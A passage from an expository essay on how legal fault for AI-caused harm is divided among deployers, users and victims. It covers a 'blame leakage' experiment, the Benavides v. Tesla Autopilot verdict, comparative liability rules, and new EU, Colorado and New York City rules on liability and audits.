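The first participant gave the deployer all of the AI's share. The second kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportion to one another. The third gave the deployer less than before and assigned the rest to the victim and the user.

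Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. Leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), when measured against a baseline that gives the AI's whole share to the deployer. The share went only to the victim in 23 judgements, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. But this count includes people like the second participant, who may simply have scaled the numbers up to 100. Leakage occurred in 27% of judgements when measured against a baseline that keeps everyone in proportion.

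The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame towards victims and users, because it doesn't assume that the deployer should inherit all of the AI's share. That assumption has some support in law, where an employer generally takes on its employee's whole share of the fault. In one Pennsylvania case, the court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%. One participant also supported the assumption, arguing that "if a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." However, inheriting the whole share is not obviously fair to a deployer that took every reasonable precaution.

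Even the lower figure may be too high. Some people would probably have changed their numbers when dividing the fault a second time, even without any news about the AI, and the researchers had no comparison group to measure this. The participants also read short descriptions, without hearing witnesses or arguing with one another as real jurors do.

The experiment only partly supports Wasserziehr. Many people do blame AI systems, as he fears. But participants who thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI in these cases. People may blame it for other reasons, perhaps because it was the last thing to act before the harm. If so, getting everyone to stop saying "hallucinate" would do little to reduce how much they blame AI.

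### The verdict against Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between a driver and the company that made the automation. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

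On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% and Tesla 33% responsible. It put the losses at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let people use it on roads it was not designed for. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

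The jury gave most of the fault to McGee, the person nearest the machine, but still held Tesla partly responsible. McGee was not a moral crumple zone, since he had taken his eyes off the road and could easily have stopped. The verdict cannot confirm or refute the finding about leakage, because nobody asked the jurors how much they would have blamed Autopilot itself.

### Dividing a $100,000 loss

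Once a jury has settled the percentages, the law has to turn them into money. Suppose someone loses $100,000 because of an AI system. The jury finds the victim 10% at fault, the user 60% and the deployer 30%, but the user has no money. What the victim recovers depends on the rule:

| Rule | How it works | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Each defendant pays only its own share | $30,000 |
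| Several liability with reallocation | The victim and the deployer split the missing share in proportion to their fault | $75,000 |
| Joint and several liability | The victim can collect everything except her own share from any defendant at fault | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | A victim who is at all at fault receives nothing | $0 |

The first three rows assume that the victim loses compensation only for her own share of the fault. Under reallocation, the victim and the deployer split the user's unpaid $60,000 one to three, so the victim bears $15,000 of it and the deployer $45,000. Some American states compromise by setting a threshold of fault. If a defendant had to be at least 51% at fault before it could owe the whole amount, this deployer would pay only $30,000.

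Contributory negligence is the hardest rule to defend, because it makes the least blameworthy person bear the whole loss. Choosing among the others is more difficult, since somebody has to bear the user's $60,000. Joint and several liability puts it on the deployer, which was three times as much at fault as the victim and could have bought insurance. But it can also make a deployer with 1% of the fault pay almost everything because no other party has money. Reallocation seems the fairest of the four here, because it considers each remaining party's degree of fault.

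The rule also determines how much harm blame leakage does. Suppose the jurors move ten points of fault from the deployer to the penniless user. Under several liability, the victim then recovers $20,000 instead of $30,000, but under joint and several liability she still recovers $90,000. If they move the ten points to the victim instead, she recovers $80,000 even under joint and several liability. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, but they concede that it protects only against leakage to the user and could burden small companies.

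In the last phase of the experiment, few participants invented fault for a rich company when they knew that this would get the victim her money, as one might worry jurors would. Of 258 judgements, 10 crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had learned only rules without such thresholds. A few of the changes look deliberate, though. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for her to receive compensation, and called it a small adjustment.

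### New liability rules in Europe and Colorado

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026 to products newly placed on the market, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The companies that supply a defective product are strictly liable for the damage, so the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the companies were careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

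This partly solves the problem of proof that Hilbert describes. But the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, not discrimination by itself, so a family that loses a flat because of a skewed ranking would have to rely on other laws. The directive is also aimed at those who make and supply products, so it would not usually cover a letting agency that uses a program.

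Colorado's new law, passed in May 2026 and in force from 1 January 2027, replaces the state's earlier AI Act. When someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination law over an important decision that an automated system materially influenced, the new law divides fault between developers and deployers according to what each did wrong. The developer would bear more of the fault if it hid a skew against parents, and the agency would bear more if it ignored a clear warning. This matches the ethics better than a rule that always makes one of them responsible. But it also gives each of them a reason to blame the other at trial, and the applicant may have to wait while experts dispute how much of the fault belongs to each.

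### Independent audits

A rejected applicant sees only her own refusal, but an auditor can send the program hundreds of applications that differ in one fact. Hilbert cites a meta-analysis of 151 independent audits in which about 8 to 10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful. Many of these audits examined what online platforms recommend, so the figure is weak evidence about tenant screening. But the audits show that outsiders can find problems without seeing inside a system.

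Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias each year and to publish a summary of the results. The audits must compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but they need not cover age or disability, so an employer could pass while using a program that rejects everyone over fifty. The employer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may be reluctant to lose a customer. A better arrangement would let a regulator choose the auditor and decide what to test.

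An audit also needs someone with the power to act on its findings. Hilbert points out that the public institutes testing AI systems in the United States and Britain cannot order a company to withdraw one. Other regulators can, but only within fields like medical devices or employment. He would like an agency with both the expertise to test AI systems and the authority to withdraw them. It would mostly leave low-risk tools like spell-checkers alone, but could require advance approval for some systems with severe consequences.

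### Whether assigning responsibility prevents harm

One could still object that this makes little practical difference, because courts act after someone has been hurt and lawsuits take years. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which Hilbert calculates is 630,000 people. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but if ChatGPT makes even a few of these people worse, a verdict three years later will come too late to help them. Damages may also be too small to matter to a large company, as Moffatt's 812 dollars surely were to Air Canada.

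Blame can make systems less safe, because a manager who expects punishment for every mistake has a reason to hide the ones she finds. This is why American pilots can report many errors to a confidential programme run by NASA, and why good supervision protects people who make honest mistakes.

These objections are strongest against blaming supervisors. No penalty will keep a tired manager alert for a fifth hour, but a penalty on the agency can persuade its owners to give her more time. Holding people responsible is therefore most useful for prevention when they can change how the work is done. A small sum per case can become a large total if thousands of customers can claim it, and a court can issue an injunction that forces a company to change its product before a full trial.

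The Munich case offers a little evidence that complaints can have an effect. After the publisher complained, Google's summary began to warn readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google attributed the change to machine learning, so the complaint may not have caused it.

Compensation can also be separate from blame. Hilbert suggests learning from the American fund for people injured by vaccines, which is funded by a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements reached without the government concluding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay victims sooner than a court would. But if every developer paid the same tax, a careless one would have little reason to improve, so each developer's contributions should rise with the harm its systems do.

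Preventing harm still depends mainly on testing, safeguards and time to check. But prevention is not the only reason to hold people responsible. If the agency refused the mother of two because of her children, she is entitled to an explanation and compensation even if no other agency learns anything from her case.
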